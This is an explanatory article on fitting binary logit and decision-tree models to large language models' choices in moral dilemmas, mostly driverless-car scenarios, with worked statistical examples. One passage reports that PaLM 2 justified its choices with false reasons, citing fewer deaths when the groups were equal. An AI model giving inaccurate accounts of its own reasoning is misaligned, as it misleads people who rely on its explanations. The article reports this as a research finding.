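# Binary logit and decision-tree methods for interpreting the choices of large language models in moral dilemmas

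## Why simple models are fitted to a language model's moral choices

A large language model is a computer system that continues text, and it underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have given these systems many moral dilemmas and required them to choose between two harmful outcomes. To estimate which features of a dilemma influenced the choices, some of these researchers use two statistical methods from the study of human decisions. The binary logit gives each feature a numerical weight, while the decision tree sorts dilemmas by a series of yes-or-no questions.

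Many of the dilemmas concern a driverless car whose brakes have failed. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) words one roughly as follows. In Case 1, the car continues ahead over a pedestrian crossing and kills two elderly men and an elderly woman, who are crossing on a red signal. In Case 2, it swerves into a concrete barrier and kills its passengers: a man, a woman and a boy. The model has to say which case is better.

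Suppose a model answers "Case 1", which saves the passengers. The two groups are the same size and each contains two males and one female, so neither size nor gender can explain the answer. But the passengers are younger than the pedestrians, and the pedestrians are breaking the law. Case 1 also protects the people inside the car, keeps the car on its course and comes first in the question. A tendency to decide by any one of these factors would produce the same answer, and so might chance.

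If a researcher asks again with only the signal changed to green, and the model's answer changes to "Case 2", the signal probably mattered in that setting. It might not have mattered with three children in the car. To learn how much the signal matters in general, and how it compares with age or the number of people at risk, the researcher needs answers to many versions of the dilemma.

### How a language model produces an answer

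Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a large language model as a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, which its developers set by training it on text. Engineers call these numbers weights, but they are unrelated to the attribute weights of a binary logit. The network handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a token score for each candidate, converts the scores into probabilities, selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats.

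The selection step usually involves chance. Under sampling, the system draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the leading candidate. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give the rule:

$$P_T(w)=\frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'}e^{s(w')/T}}$$

Here *s(w)* is the token score of candidate *w*, *T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over all candidates. Suppose a model has already written "Case" and gives "1" a token score of 2 and "2" a token score of 1, with every other token negligible. It will answer "Case 1" about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5, and 62% at temperature 2. Asking the question once at temperature 1 therefore gives roughly a one in four chance of recording the less likely answer.

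Commercial services vary in their answers even at temperature 0, where the system always takes the highest-scoring token, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, is that the load on the server changes from moment to moment, and with it the number of requests that the server processes together. This slightly alters the rounding in the arithmetic, which can change which token scores highest when two are nearly tied. Researchers therefore often repeat their questions. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) put every version of every problem to each model three times and counted how many answers favoured a given option.

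Asking a language model to explain its moral choices can produce false reasons. Takemoto asked for explanations from PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model that tended to save less fit people over athletes. The scenarios in this test involved two equal-sized groups of pedestrians, with no traffic signal and no swerving. The model often justified its choice with the words "Because this will result in the death of fewer people", although the groups were equal. It frequently gave the same justification after saving the smaller of two unequal groups, so these choices did not come from an accurate count of the dead. A model generates its explanations word by word, just as it generates its choices, and can produce a familiar phrase whether or not it fits the case.

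It is hard to explain a language model's moral choices directly from its internal numbers. Companies with closed models sell access to the answers but keep the network private. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations and had to rely on published estimates even for the size of the proprietary ones, because their makers do not disclose it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the file contains up to hundreds of billions of numbers, none of them labelled with a meaning such as "spares pedestrians".

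### Attributes, levels and the fitted model

An outsider can always observe how a model's answers change when the question changes. In choice experiments, an attribute is a feature of an option that the experimenter varies, such as the age of the people at risk, and a level is one of the values the attribute can take. In a forced choice, the model must pick one of the options and may not abstain or call them equal. Language models do not always comply. In his 2023 study, Takemoto discarded replies that did not settle on either case, about 5% of those from GPT-4 and 20% of those from a small version of Meta's Llama 2.

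A full factorial design contains every combination of attribute levels. The dilemma of the elderly pedestrians could have four attributes with two levels each: which group rides in the car, whether the signal is red or green, whether the pedestrians are in the car's path or in the other lane, and which outcome the question lists first. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions. Eight have a red signal and eight a green one, and the two sets match in every other respect. If a model spares the pedestrians in three of the red versions and seven of the green ones, the green signal has raised the rate by 50 percentage points, averaged over the other three attributes. This figure estimates the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the probability of a choice when one attribute changes level.

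The number of versions of a dilemma grows quickly with the number of attributes. *Where is morality on wheels?* (Xu, Sengar and colleagues, 2025) applied both the logit and the tree to GPT-4. Its design had eight attributes with three levels and one with two, which gives 3⁸ × 2 = 13,122 scenarios. That is too many answers for anyone to take in by reading them, so the researcher looks for a much simpler rule, the fitted model, that takes the same attributes and returns nearly the same choices. The logit in the GPT-4 study has twelve coefficients, which fit in a short table, and a reader can work out by hand what it predicts for any dilemma in the design.

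Freedman and Toni did something similar with practical choices between drugs, public policies and software products. Each option had four attributes, each at a low, medium or high level. For each subject area and model setting, they fitted a logit with five coefficients to 4,800 answers, then tested it on problems not used in the fitting. They call the result an "operational reconstruction of local decision structure" and do not treat it as direct access to the truth about the decision. This caution is sensible because a simple rule can reproduce most of a system's choices even when the system works in an entirely different way.

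### Prediction, cause and reason

It is easy to confuse what predicts a choice, what causes it, and what the chooser took as a reason for it.

Prediction is the easiest aim to test, because forecasts can be compared with new choices. But a model can forecast choices accurately and still be wrong about what produces them. The economist Daniel McFadden, who developed the modern form of the logit choice model, described an example in Access Magazine. In the early 1970s his team surveyed travellers around San Francisco to forecast the use of BART, a rail system that had not yet opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. Yet by his own account they were, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons", because they had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many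 would keep using buses once the trains were running.

A feature of a dilemma causes a choice if changing that feature would have changed the choice. Designed experiments are much better than ordinary records of behaviour for identifying such causes. If the pedestrians who cross on red in a set of dilemmas are always elderly and the others are always young, age predicts the answers just as well as the signal does, and no amount of data from that set will separate the two. A full factorial design separates them by having old and young people cross on red equally often. The experiment then supports a causal claim about how often, on average, changing particular words in the question changes the answer. This average may hide opposite effects in different settings, and it does not show what happens inside the network between the question and the answer.

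A single choice is harder to explain. Researchers usually identify the attribute that contributed most to the choice according to the fitted model, called the fitted driver. The fitted driver still describes only the fitted model, so Freedman and Toni tested it by deleting one attribute from the question, or setting it to the same level for both options, and checking whether the language model's choice changed.

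A reason is a consideration that the chooser treats as counting in favour of an option. People can be wrong about their own reasons, and whether a language model has reasons in this sense is an open question. Researchers can, however, record the stated reason, which is the attribute or argument that the model gives for its choice. The PaLM 2 replies show that a stated reason can misdescribe the dilemma. Even a true stated reason may not have influenced the answer. For example, a model may correctly mention the red signal, yet make the same choice when the signal is green.

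### Where the methods came from

Around 1970 transport planners forecast traffic with "gravity models", in which the flow between two parts of a city depended on their sizes and the travel time between them. These models were little use for predicting the effects of a new railway or a rerouted bus. In 1971 McFadden proposed modelling each traveller's choice between car and bus instead. Because tastes differ, people facing the same fare and waiting time choose differently, but the share choosing each option changes predictably with its attributes. The logit formula was older, and psychologists had already worked on theories of choice. McFadden turned these ideas into a practical method, which he presented in a November 1972 working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. He shared the 2000 economics prize in memory of Alfred Nobel for his work on discrete choice,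 according to the Nobel organisation's page *Daniel L. McFadden*.

McFadden's account of travellers' choices does not fully carry over to language models, because its probabilities reflect a population of people with different tastes, whereas a language model is a single system. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which infers from a model's choices how much money it would trade for a given feature, acknowledges this difference and avoids the variant of the logit that lets the weights differ between individuals. The remaining variation in the language model's choices must come from sampling or from aspects of the question that the fitted model leaves out.

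*Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* (Loh, 2014) traces decision trees to a 1963 algorithm for predicting numerical quantities. A version for predicting categories followed in 1972. Statisticians showed little interest in either at first, partly because the early trees could fit chance patterns in the data. The method became widely accepted after 1984, when Leo Breiman and three colleagues published *Classification and Regression Trees*. Their procedure, known as CART, grows a large tree and then cuts it back to the size that predicts best.

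The dilemmas come from a survey of people. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built a website that showed visitors two possible outcomes of a brake failure and asked which they preferred. It collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors. Six described the people or animals at risk: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Each session had 13 scenarios, two for each of the first six factors and one completely random.

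The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing a group was 49 percentage points higher when its members were young than when they were elderly. The preference for letting the car stay on course was much weaker, at 6 points.

The survey did not use a full factorial design because, as Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement, some combinations make no sense. Passengers, for example, cannot cross a road illegally. The team instead drew scenarios at random within limits and corrected for those limits in the analysis. Every scenario about age or gender also varied position, legality and swerving, so Xu and colleagues overstate the point when they object that the survey changes only one factor per scenario and that its data therefore do not suit regression. But a standard scenario did not set age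 against gender or fitness against number, and a researcher who wants to weigh such attributes against each other needs a design that crosses them.

Researchers differ over what a simple model fitted to a language model's moral choices shows. One view is that it reveals stable priorities. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) lends this some support, finding that 36 of 60 sets of choices, from five language models, were consistent with a single ranking of moral principles. Another view is that the fitted weights are largely a product of the question. Bigman and Gray (2020) made a similar argument about human respondents in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, where they argued that the Moral Machine's "trolley-type" format had produced its respondents' apparent wish to treat lives unequally. The most cautious view is that the fitted model only summarises behaviour.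 McFadden (1976) had already recognised this use in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, writing that such models "can be used (misused) in empirical analysis without reference to choice theoretic foundations".

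## How a binary logit turns choices into attribute weights

A binary logit gives each of two options a score, called its utility, and converts the difference between the scores into a probability of choosing one option over the other. A researcher fits the logit to recorded choices by finding the attribute weights that make those choices most probable.

In an invented dilemma, option A saves three older people and option B saves two younger ones. A logit fitted to a language model's answers to many dilemmas of this kind might assign a weight of 0.8 to each extra person saved, a weight of 0.5 to saving the younger group, and a constant of 0.2 to option A regardless of whom it saves.

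### From utility to probability

The utility of each option has two parts:

$$U_A=V_A+\varepsilon_A,\qquad U_B=V_B+\varepsilon_B$$

The systematic part, *V*, is calculated from the attributes and their weights. The random term, ε, stands for everything else that affects the choice. In the example, *V* is 0.2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 for option A and 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 = 2.1 for option B, so A is ahead by 0.5.

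The logit assumes that the chooser picks the option with the higher total utility, including the random term, so the choice is A whenever ε_B − ε_A is less than 0.5. Only the difference between the utilities matters, so adding ten to both would not change the choice.

To get a probability from this rule, the researcher has to assume something about how the random terms vary. The logit treats them as independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two such draws follows a symmetrical curve called the logistic distribution, which leads to the formula:

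$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A-V_B)}}$$

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 0.5 gives 0.62, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. The probability approaches 1 as the difference grows but never reaches it.

Train (2012), in *Logit*, traces how theorists came to use the Gumbel distribution. In 1959 Luce derived the logit formula without any random terms, by assuming that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is available. Marley later showed that Gumbel terms produce the same formula, and McFadden proved the converse. The formula is also practical because it is short and easy to compute.

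It can also be written in terms of odds. The odds of A are its probability divided by the probability of B, here about 1.65, and their natural logarithm is a simple weighted sum:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=0.2+0.8\,n+0.5\,y$$

Here *n* is the number of people A saves minus the number B saves. The value of *y* is 1 if A saves the younger group, −1 if B does, and 0 if the groups are the same age. In the example, *n* is 1 and *y* is −1, which again gives 0.5.

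### Finding the weights

Three simpler dilemmas are enough to work out the weights. With two identical groups, the log-odds equal the constant, 0.2, and the language model chooses A 55% of the time. If A saves one more person and the ages match, the log-odds are 1.0 and the rate is 73%. If the groups are the same size and A saves the younger one, the log-odds are 0.7 and the rate is 67%. A researcher who observed exactly these rates could convert them to log-odds and subtract the constant to get the weights, which are 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 for an extra person and 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 for being younger.

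Observed rates come from a limited number of answers, however, and no set of weights will match all of them exactly. Researchers therefore use maximum likelihood. For each candidate set of weights, a computer works out how probable the recorded answers would be, and it keeps the set that makes them most probable. In practice it adds logarithms instead of multiplying many small probabilities:

$$\ln L=\sum_j\left[y_j\ln p_j+(1-y_j)\ln(1-p_j)\right]$$

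In this formula, *y_j* is 1 if answer *j* was A and 0 if it was B, and *p_j* is the probability of A under the candidate weights. Suppose the language model answers the original dilemma ten times and chooses A seven times. The weights above give a log-likelihood of −6.24. Doubling all three coefficients improves it slightly to −6.13. The best possible value is −6.11, when *p_j* is 0.7.

Many combinations of the three coefficients give a probability of 0.7, so one dilemma cannot determine them. The researcher needs dilemmas in which number, age and label vary separately. Some dilemmas are also more informative than others. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) fitted logits to twelve language models' choices between investment portfolios. They left out of these fits any pair in which one portfolio had both the higher expected return and the lower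 risk. Choosing the better portfolio there reveals very little about how much return a language model would give up for safety. For a language model that favours both youth and numbers, the moral equivalent would be a choice between saving three young people and saving two old ones.

### Reading the coefficients

A weight of 0.8 means that each extra person saved by A raises the log-odds of A by 0.8. Most readers find it easier to interpret the odds ratio, which is *e* raised to the power of the weight. Each extra person multiplies the odds of A by 2.23, and saving the younger group multiplies them by 1.65.

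An odds ratio multiplies the odds, not the probability. If A saves four people instead of three, the probability of A in the example rises from 0.62 to 0.79, a factor of only 1.26. If the utility difference were already 3, the same extra person would raise the probability from 0.95 to 0.98. Glasgow (2022) describes odds ratios and such changes in probability, called first differences, as common ways to interpret a logit. A researcher who reports a first difference has to say which dilemma it starts from.

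The size of a weight also depends on the unit. The weight of 0.8 is per person, so in a design where the groups differ by up to four people, the number of people can contribute as much as 3.2 to the utility difference, while age can contribute at most 0.5. Comparing 0.8 with 0.5 directly would greatly understate how often the number of people decides the outcome.

A standard error estimates how much a coefficient would typically vary if the researcher repeated the experiment. The computer calculates it from how sharply the log-likelihood falls on either side of its peak. Suppose a language model chooses between two identical groups, A and B, 100 times and picks A 55 times. The estimated constant and its standard error are both 0.20. An approximate 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 0.6, so these answers do not show whether the model favours A. With 2,500 answers at the same rate, the standard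 error would fall to 0.04 and the preference for A would be clear.

In travel studies, the logit's constant represents a general preference for one option. Lecture slides for *ResEcon 703*, an econometrics course, assign a constant to both car and bus and show that only the difference between the two affects the choice. In a dilemma with options called A and B, the constant captures any effect of the label or of being listed first. It also includes the effect of anything else that is always true of option A. If A always means that the car continues ahead, the constant combines any preference for not swerving with any preference for the letter A.

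Buchanan and Foster separated the two influences by asking each question again with the labels swapped and taking half the difference between the two log-odds. In the invented dilemma, the original order gives 0.5 and the swapped order gives 0.2 − 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.1. Half the difference is 0.3, which is the effect of the extra person (0.8) minus the effect of youth (0.5). The constant cancels out if it is equally strong in both orders. It can be very strong. When Buchanan and Foster offered GPT-4o two identical portfolios, it put nearly all its probability on one of the letters, whereas an unbiased chooser would have split it evenly.

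The basic logit assumes that an extra person counts for the same amount in every dilemma. An interaction term, the product of two attributes, lets that amount vary. Suppose some of the accidents happen at night. Darkness affects both options equally, so it cancels out of the utility difference and cannot have an ordinary weight, but it can still change how much the number of people matters. With an interaction weight of −0.3, an extra person would count for 0.8 by day and 0.5 by night, and the probability of A in the example would fall from 0.62 to 0.55 at night. A design with many attributes has many possible interactions, and a researcher who leaves out an important one gets a weight that averages over quite different situations.

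**Pseudo-R-squared.** The most common measure of fit compares the log-likelihood of the fitted logit with that of a logit containing only a constant:

$$\text{pseudo-}R^2=1-\frac{\ln L_{\text{fitted}}}{\ln L_{\text{constant only}}}$$

A pseudo-R-squared of zero means the attributes add nothing to the prediction, and a value close to 1 means the logit gives a high probability to nearly every answer the language model chose. The pseudo-R-squared is not the percentage of choices the logit gets right. Suppose every dilemma in a set has a true probability of 0.62 for one option and 0.38 for the other, with the labels balanced. A logit that gave exactly these probabilities would have a pseudo-R-squared of only 0.04, because the choices are close to random. A low value can therefore mean either that the researcher left out something important or that the language model's answers vary a lot by chance.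 In Buchanan and Foster's data, the values for five commercial models ranged from 0.43 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 0.89 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

### Scale and trade-offs

If the researcher doubles all three coefficients in the example, to 1.6, 1.0 and 0.4, the utility difference doubles to 1.0 and the probability of A rises from 0.62 to 0.73. The new weights describe a more decisive chooser, but the balance between the attributes is the same. Saving the younger group is worth 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 of an extra person in the original logit and 1.0 / 1.6 = 0.625 in the doubled version.

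A second language model might have these larger weights because it feels the pull of both attributes more strongly, so to speak, or because its choices contain less noise. The answers cannot distinguish these explanations. The general formula includes a scale parameter, μ, which is larger when the random terms vary less:

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu(V_A-V_B)}}$$

The variance of each random term is π²/(6μ²), according to TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, so doubling the scale μ halves the term's standard deviation. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* explains that the data determine only the product of μ and each weight. Researchers usually set μ to 1, so published weights already include the scale. As μ approaches zero, the two options become equally likely whatever their attributes, and as μ grows without limit, the probability of choosing the option with the higher systematic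 utility approaches 1.

The scale multiplies every weight, so it cancels when one weight is divided by another. Researchers can therefore compare these ratios, or trade-offs, between language models, but not the raw weights. In the portfolio study, the weight on expected return ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B, an almost fortyfold difference. The trade-off between risk and return varied by a factor of less than four across all twelve models. Gemma 2 9B had more than six times the return weight of Llama 3.1 8B, but the two had nearly the same aversion to risk.

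The same method expresses the constant as a number of people. In the invented logit, being option A is worth 0.2 / 0.8, or a quarter of a person.

A trade-off is a ratio of two weights, so it is unreliable when the denominator is close to zero. If a language model barely responds to the number of people saved, dividing by that weight can give a trade-off that is enormous or changes sign from one sample to the next. Even when the denominator is not close to zero, the ratio is less certain than the weights it comes from. If the weights of 0.8 and 0.5 each have a standard error of 0.1 and their errors are unrelated, the delta method, the usual approximation, gives the trade-off of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 a standard error of about 0.15.

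Raw weights can also differ between two logits fitted to the same answers. Adding an attribute that explains some of the remaining variation shrinks the random term, so the weights on the other attributes tend to grow in magnitude, even if the new attribute is unrelated to those attributes.

### What the random term means for a language model

The Nobel Prize (2018) background paper on McFadden's work contrasts two accounts of randomness in human choice. Psychologists generally treated choice as intrinsically probabilistic, so the same person might decide differently on another occasion. McFadden treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst did not know. Either account can apply to a language model, depending on its temperature.

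At positive temperature, a language model samples its answer at random. Buchanan and Foster prove that ordinary sampling is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise, multiplied by the temperature, to every token score and picking the token with the highest total. The logit assumes this same process, so it describes exactly how the answers arise if the gap between the token scores for "A" and "B" is a weighted sum of the attributes. The temperature then sets the scale of the fitted weights. A language model with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 at temperature 1 would have weights of 1.6 and 1.0 at temperature 0.5, even though the network itself is unchanged.

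The proof applies to a single token, and Buchanan and Foster tested only models that answered immediately. When a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, chance affects every word, so the noise in the final choice need not follow the Gumbel distribution. The logit may still fit well as an approximation.

At temperature zero there is no sampling noise, so apart from the server's small rounding effects, the random term stands only for what the formula leaves out, such as the wording, an interaction between attributes, or a threshold that a weighted sum cannot represent. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* describes this term as unobserved variation across dilemmas. A fitted probability of 0.62 therefore means that the language model chooses A in roughly 62% of dilemmas with a utility difference of about 0.5, not that it would choose A in 62 of 100 repetitions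 of the same dilemma.

Influences that the formula omits may affect whole groups of dilemmas in the same way, which matters for the standard errors. If a language model treats every dilemma involving a child differently and the formula leaves this out, the resulting errors do not cancel out as independent noise would. At positive temperature, the random term usually contains both sampling noise and omitted influences, and repeating each question helps to tell them apart.

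### Fitting repeated answers and token probabilities

When a researcher asks each question several times, the data for each dilemma are a count. If the language model chooses A in *Y_j* of *n_j* valid answers to dilemma *j*, the log-likelihood becomes:

$$\ln L=\sum_j\left[Y_j\ln p_j+(n_j-Y_j)\ln(1-p_j)\right]$$

The invented dilemma might be one row of data, with a number difference of 1, an age difference of −1, and six choices of A out of ten. Fitting the logit to counts produces the same weights as giving each answer its own row. Freedman and Toni fitted their logits to counts out of three.

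Ten answers to each of 100 dilemmas provide less information than one answer to each of 1,000 dilemmas, because answers to the same dilemma share whatever the formula leaves out about it. A careful researcher calculates standard errors that allow for this grouping. Ignoring it would be a severe mistake at temperature zero, where ten identical answers would add no information but would shrink the apparent standard errors to less than a third of their proper size.

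Some systems also provide the probabilities of possible answers. If a language model gives "A" a probability of 0.60, "B" 0.37, and all other tokens 0.03, the log-odds of A over B are ln(0.60 / 0.37), or 0.48. A researcher can calculate these log-odds for every dilemma and fit the weights by ordinary linear regression, without sampling any answers. Buchanan and Foster did this for seven open-weight models, running the network once for each version of a question.

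A language model may have separate tokens for "A" with and without a space in front, and the researcher should add their probabilities together. The researcher also has to turn off settings that exclude unlikely tokens, because they can turn a small probability into zero. Some language models also assign a lot of probability to tokens that are not valid answers, about a quarter in the case of Llama 3.1 70B.

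Token probabilities are most useful when a language model is nearly certain. If "A" has a probability of 0.9999, a hundred samples will almost certainly all be A, and the same is true at 0.99999. The log-odds are 9.2 in the first case and 11.5 in the second, so the regression can still measure how the attributes affect them.

### When a language model follows a rule without exception

If a language model always saves the larger group, maximum likelihood gives no finite weight for the number of people saved. For groups that differ by one person, a weight of 1 gives the observed choice a probability of 0.73, a weight of 5 gives 0.993, and a weight of 10 gives 0.99995. Every increase improves the fit, so the log-likelihood has no peak. Statisticians call this pattern of choices "separation". Albert and Anderson proved in 1984 that separation is necessary and sufficient for at least one estimate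 to be infinite, as *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) recounts.

Software often prints a number anyway, but that number depends on when the program stops searching, according to *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model-Based Regression Standardization*, and the standard errors grow towards infinity. A weight of 18 with a standard error in the thousands is a typical sign of separation, not evidence that the attribute had no effect.

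Separation usually arises from strong effects or too little data, and language models often produce strong effects. In the hotel-room experiments of *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro always took the cheapest room when the guest was a student on a tight budget, and the researchers could not fit a logit to its choices.

A combination of attributes can also cause separation. A language model that always picked the option with the higher score under the weights of 0.8 and 0.5, with no constant and no noise, would save the larger group whenever the sizes differed and the younger group whenever they were equal. Any value of youth greater than zero and less than one person would lead to the same choices, so the researcher could not recover the figure of 0.625. Some noise helps because the rate at which a language model departs from its usual choice shows how close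 the decision was.

One remedy is to penalise extreme weights. The method that David Firth proposed in 1993 adds a term to the log-likelihood:

$$\ln L^*(\beta)=\ln L(\beta)+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det I(\beta)$$

*I*(β) is the Fisher information, which measures how much information the answers would provide about the weights if β were their true values. When the weights become huge, every predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, the information shrinks towards zero, and the added term falls without limit. The sum therefore has a peak at finite weights. *Existence of Firth's modified estimates in binomial regression models* (2023) proves that a logit always has such a peak, provided that no attribute is an exact combination of the others.

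The weight still needs careful interpretation because it can grow with the number of dilemmas even when the language model chooses the same way every time. For example, a logit might have only one attribute, number, and be fitted to *N* dilemmas in which the groups always differ by one person and the language model always saves the larger. Firth's method then gives a weight of ln(2*N* + 1), which is 3.7 for 20 dilemmas and 6.0 for 200. A trade-off calculated from such a weight would also change with the sample size.

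Another remedy is to drop the attribute responsible for the infinite estimate. *Bias Reduction as a Remedy to the Consequences of Infinite Estimates* (2021) notes that econometricians typically do this, and warns against it. Here, it would discard the only attribute that explains the choices. Collecting more data until an exception appears gives adequate estimates, but *Bring More Data!* found it less efficient than applying Firth's method to the original data. It also fails if a language model follows its rule strictly, because no exception will ever appear.

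Reporting the rule itself is often better, as in "The language model saved the larger group in 200 of 200 dilemmas." If the dilemmas were a random sample, the researcher can add that the true rate of exceptions is probably below 1.5%. If the design also includes dilemmas with groups of equal size, a separate logit fitted to those cases can show how the language model breaks ties.

If a language model answers "A" to every dilemma, a large enough constant fits every answer by itself, and the attribute weights could take almost any values. The answers show only that no attribute in the design was strong enough to overcome the preference for A. The pseudo-R-squared is undefined, because the logit with only a constant already fits perfectly and the formula divides by zero. Firth's method would still produce weights, but they would come from the penalty and the design. The same problem arises if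 the researcher records each answer as "saved the pedestrians" or "saved the passengers" and the language model always saves the pedestrians. To estimate the attribute weights, the researcher needs either token probabilities or harder dilemmas that make the language model change its answer.

### Measuring average effects, or ranking whole options

The AMCE, the average effect of changing one attribute's level, avoids many of these difficulties because it needs no utility formula. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) used it to compare 52 language models, most of them on 10,000 or 50,000 driverless-car dilemmas each. A language model that always saves the larger group has an AMCE of 1 for number. One that always answers "Case 1" has an AMCE of zero for every attribute, as long as the order of the cases is balanced.

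However, the AMCE depends on which scenarios the researcher averaged over. Suppose the weights are again 0.8 and 0.5, there is no constant, and one group is always younger than the other. If the groups are always the same size, being younger raises a group's chance of rescue from 38% to 62%, so the AMCE is 24 percentage points. If their sizes always differ by three, being younger raises the larger group's chance from 87% to 95% and the smaller group's from 5% to 13%. The AMCE is then only 8 points, although the weight on youth is the same. A correctly specified logit would recover that weight from either set of dilemmas. When the logit is badly specified and does not recover it, the AMCE is at least an accurate average for the scenarios used.

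The AMCE also depends on how noisy the chooser is. Doubling the weights raises the effect of youth in equal-sized groups from 24 to 46 points while the trade-off stays the same. For the GPT-4 family, bin Ahmad and Takemoto found values above 0.9 for saving humans over animals and larger groups over smaller ones, compared with about 0.6 for people, and they interpret this as a much stronger preference. Some of the gap may arise simply because the human figure averages over millions of people who disagree with one another, which pulls it towards zero.

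The Bradley-Terry model suits a different question, namely which of several whole options a chooser ranks highest. It gives each option *i* a single strength, θ_i, and predicts each comparison from the difference:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

Statisticians use the Bradley-Terry model to rate sports teams, and *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* applies it to basketball. In moral dilemmas, the competitors might be values such as honesty and loyalty, with each dilemma counting as a match. The formula is the same as the logit's. If "three older people" and "two younger people" were competitors, their strengths might be 2.4 and 2.1, which are the utilities from the example without the constant. But the logit builds these numbers from attributes, so it can also predict a choice between four older people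 and one child. Bradley-Terry estimates each strength separately, so it cannot predict choices involving an option that never competed. It suits options that do not break down into attributes, such as honesty and loyalty.

A single list of strengths cannot represent a cycle, in which a language model prefers honesty to loyalty, loyalty to fairness, and fairness to honesty. Cycles were rare among the portfolios in Buchanan and Foster's study. Eleven of the twelve models were consistent in at least 95% of the testable sets of three, and Claude 4.5 Haiku was consistent in 86%. Luce's assumption also implies that adding a third, clearly inferior portfolio should not change the odds between the original two, but the odds shifted in every model, and by a large amount in some. Weights or strengths estimated from forced choices between two options may therefore poorly predict what the same model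 would choose among three.

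## How a decision tree turns choices into rules

A decision tree uses yes-or-no questions, rather than weights or utilities, to divide the dilemmas into groups, and it predicts the most common choice in each final group, or leaf. A small tree might give two rules: the language model saves pedestrians who cross legally, and when pedestrians cross on red, it saves the passengers only if they outnumber the pedestrians.

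The standard way to build a tree is Breiman and colleagues' CART procedure. *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines* (Therneau and Atkinson, 2019) explains a version for the statistical language R, and scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* documents one for Python.

### Choosing the first split

Suppose a language model answers 100 driverless-car dilemmas in which Case 1 saves the pedestrians and Case 2 saves the passengers. It chooses Case 1 in 80 and Case 2 in 20. The pedestrians cross legally in 60 of the dilemmas and against a red light in the other 40. The passengers outnumber the pedestrians in half of each group.

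CART begins with all 100 choices in one group and measures how mixed they are. The usual measure is the Gini impurity:

$$G=1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

Here *p_k* is the share of choices that went to case *k*, so the impurity is 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. It would be 0 if every choice were the same and 0.5 if the two cases were chosen equally often. An impurity of 0.32 means that someone who guessed each choice at random, saying "Case 1" 80% of the time and "Case 2" 20% of the time, would be wrong 32% of the time.

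The program then tries every possible way of dividing the group in two by a single attribute. An attribute with two levels allows one split. A numerical attribute allows a split between each pair of neighbouring values, so group sizes of 2, 4 and 6 allow two. For each candidate, the program averages the impurity of the left and right groups, weighted by their sizes:

$$G_{\text{split}}=\frac{n_L}{n}G_L+\frac{n_R}{n}G_R$$

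Splitting on the signal gives a group of 60 legal crossings, with 58 choices of Case 1 and 2 of Case 2, and a group of 40 illegal crossings, with 22 choices of Case 1 and 18 of Case 2. Their impurities are 0.064 and 0.495, for a weighted average of 0.6 × 0.064 + 0.4 × 0.495 = 0.237. Splitting instead on whether the passengers outnumber the pedestrians gives 35 choices of Case 1 and 15 of Case 2 in one group, and 45 and 5 in the other, for a weighted average of 0.300. The tree splits on the signal first because that lowers the impurity more.

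This split changes no predictions because Case 1 is still the more common choice in both groups. A tree that stopped here would get the same 20 dilemmas wrong. If CART chose splits by counting errors, it would not favor this split, even though the split puts 18 of the 20 exceptions in one group. Therneau and Atkinson use a similar example to explain why CART measures impurity instead.

Some programs use log loss instead of Gini impurity. Log loss is the negative of the log-likelihood from the binary logit, averaged over the answers. Therneau and Atkinson note that the two measures nearly always pick the same split when there are only two possible choices.

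### Growing and pruning the tree

CART now looks for a further split within each group. Among the 40 illegal crossings, the language model chooses Case 2 in 14 of the 20 dilemmas where the passengers outnumber the pedestrians and in only 4 of the other 20. Splitting the group by whether passengers outnumber pedestrians lowers its impurity from 0.495 to 0.37 and creates the first leaf that predicts Case 2. Among the legal crossings, the model chooses Case 2 once in each half, so the same split would not reduce impurity and CART leaves the group whole. The finished tree has three leaves and predicts 88 of the 100 choices correctly.

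A leaf also gives each case a probability, equal to the share of the leaf's choices that went to that case. The probability of Case 2 is 3%, 20% and 70% in the three leaves.

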